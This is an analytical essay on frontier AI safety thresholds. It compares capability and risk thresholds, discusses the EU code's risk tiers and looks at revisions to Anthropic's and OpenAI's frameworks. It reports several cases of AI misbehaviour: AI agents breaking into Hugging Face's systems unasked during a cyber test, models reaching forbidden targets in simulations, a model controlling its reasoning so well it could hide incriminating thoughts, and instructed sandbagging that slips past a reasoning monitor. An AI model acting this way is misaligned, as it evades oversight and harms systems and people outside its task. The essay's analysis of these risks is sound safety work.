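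The highest-value rule would correctly rate Astra as Critical, but would not show which domain the rating came from. Astra did not reach the Critical threshold on any of OpenAI's four current tests of biological design, so its cyber level does not justify treating a vaccine researcher's questions as if the model could design a new virus.

Astra resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol and broke fewer safety restrictions in OpenAI's tests, but it is also harder to monitor. A combined safety score could have risen and hidden this weakness. When the UK's AI Security Institute told the models what their written reasoning could contain, Astra complied in 93% of cases and Sol in 48%. A model that can control its reasoning this well could keep incriminating thoughts out of it.

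### Capability or probability of harm

Capability thresholds leave out how many people would misuse a model and how well the safeguards would stop them. A risk threshold covers both by limiting the probability of a given harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024) that risk thresholds are better in principle because they address what people care about, but that current risk estimates are too unreliable to base release decisions on. They propose that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use this to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those for decisions. They also think regulators should eventually set the acceptable risk.

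A survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), shows how a risk threshold and a capability threshold can give different results. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused pandemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. This estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, and fell to 0.4% if models also had safeguards and DNA orders were screened. If a regulator allowed AI to add at most 0.2 percentage points, AI would exceed the limit without these measures, adding 1.2 points, but stay within it with them, adding 0.1. AI would cross a capability threshold based on the same test in both cases.

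The forecasts also show why Koessler and colleagues are cautious. Most experts expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but the institute found that a model had already done so by the time the survey came out. If experts misjudge what current models can do, they may also misjudge the resulting harm.

Some researchers try to build the probability up from smaller estimates. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Barrett, Murray and colleagues divide nine kinds of cyberattack into steps. They start from the risk without AI, then estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. A simulation combines the estimates into a range. Readers can challenge each assumption, but people or language models still have to guess how a benchmark score changes an attacker's chances. The results are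 a form of expected loss and need the same evidence as other estimates of expected loss.

Anthropic has moved towards judging overall risk, but it still states its main conclusions in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed as "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from it as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One reader might take these as probabilities of 1% and 75%, which leaves a risk of 0.25%. Another might take them as 5% and 55%, which leaves 2.25%, nine times as much.

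For now, a capability threshold is a better trigger for safeguards than a risk estimate, because outsiders can repeat a test more easily than they can check a forecast. Google DeepMind's capability threshold for cyberattacks already requires its staff to estimate risk, because a model reaches the threshold only if it gives enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale".

### Risk tiers in the EU code

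The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and requires measurable risk tiers for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Developers must define the tiers by capability but may add estimates of risk or measures of how a model tends to behave. They must explain why the risk at each tier is acceptable and leave a safety margin for uncertainty.

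Each danger needs at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. Astra has reached Critical, the higher of OpenAI's two cybersecurity levels, so OpenAI needs a level above it or a different set of tiers. Otherwise, OpenAI would give the next model the same rating even if it could successfully attack the fully hardened targets that Astra couldn't.

### Thresholds crossed as a precaution

OpenAI rates Astra High in biology and chemistry as a precaution. The rating is based on four tests, with thresholds that OpenAI set from the scores of human experts. Because Astra refuses some questions, OpenAI also calculates Astra's score with every refusal counted as correct.

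| Test | Score | Score with refusals as correct | Mark for High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra passes three of the four marks, but it passes the third only if refusals count. OpenAI may retire the last two tests because models already score close to the maximum on them. Astra would then be above the mark on one remaining test and below it on the other. OpenAI says laboratory studies with people might still change the rating.

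Precaution makes sense when wrongly judging a model to be below a threshold could lead to many deaths, and when the model might be able to score low on purpose without being caught. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide this, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught it less than 11% of the time. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that secretly underperformed. It has not shown that Astra underperforms without being told to, but a low score is weaker evidence of safety for Astra than it was for earlier models.

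The drawback is that a model gets the same label whether it has reached a threshold or the developer cannot rule that out. In 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, according to the model's *System card*. Publishing a confidence level beside each rating would let readers distinguish the two cases.

### Risks that combine across domains

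In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test, though nobody had asked them to. The danger came from the agents' hacking skill combined with their readiness to stray from the assigned task, but a capability threshold measures only the skill.

OpenAI's safeguards for Critical cyber capability now have to cover both misuse by people and attacks that the model starts by itself. In a simulation based on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of runs, while Astra, the more capable model, did so in none. OpenAI cautions that finding no failures in such tests doesn't establish that Astra is reliable elsewhere.

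Cyber capability can also undermine biological safeguards. An attacker who uses one model to steal another's weights can then remove that model's refusals. RAND's levels assume that a given budget buys a certain amount of human skill, but an attacker with a model like Astra might do for $10,000 what used to take a team of professionals. The security level for a model's weights should therefore depend on everything the model can do and on the tools attackers now have. Separate thresholds for biology and cybersecurity don't ensure this.

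### Duties the developer can rewrite

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also replaced fixed yes-or-no thresholds with more emphasis on overall risk, and began to publish regular risk reports, which it said cover its safeguards and security as well as its models' capabilities.

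The argument about rivals has some force, since a pause by one company doesn't remove a capability from the world. But a company is most tempted to cut corners when it faces competition, so the old pledge would have mattered most in the situation where the new policy no longer requires a pause.

Anthropic later changed the wording of CB-2, which it calls a clarification. The earlier text covered models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under version 3.3, a model has to be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic says it kept Opus 5.5 below CB-2 because the model can't fully replace scarce experts, which closely matches the new wording. A model that can't replace experts could still greatly help a team that already has them.

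*Preparedness Framework* version 2 did not fully set out OpenAI's duties for Critical models. It required the company to halt further development until it had specified safeguards for that level. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and delayed larger runs for longer. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting the framework, most of which dates to 2023. OpenAI was therefore deciding what to require of Critical models while deciding whether Astra was one. It could use what it had learned from the Hugging Face attack, but it also knew how much each new requirement would delay its own product.

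Thresholds have to change as evidence improves, and a company that could never revise them would write weaker ones. The EU code lets developers revise their frameworks but requires them to give the EU's AI Office each updated version within five business days. A developer could make changes to a threshold easier to judge by rating its latest model under both the old and the new wording.
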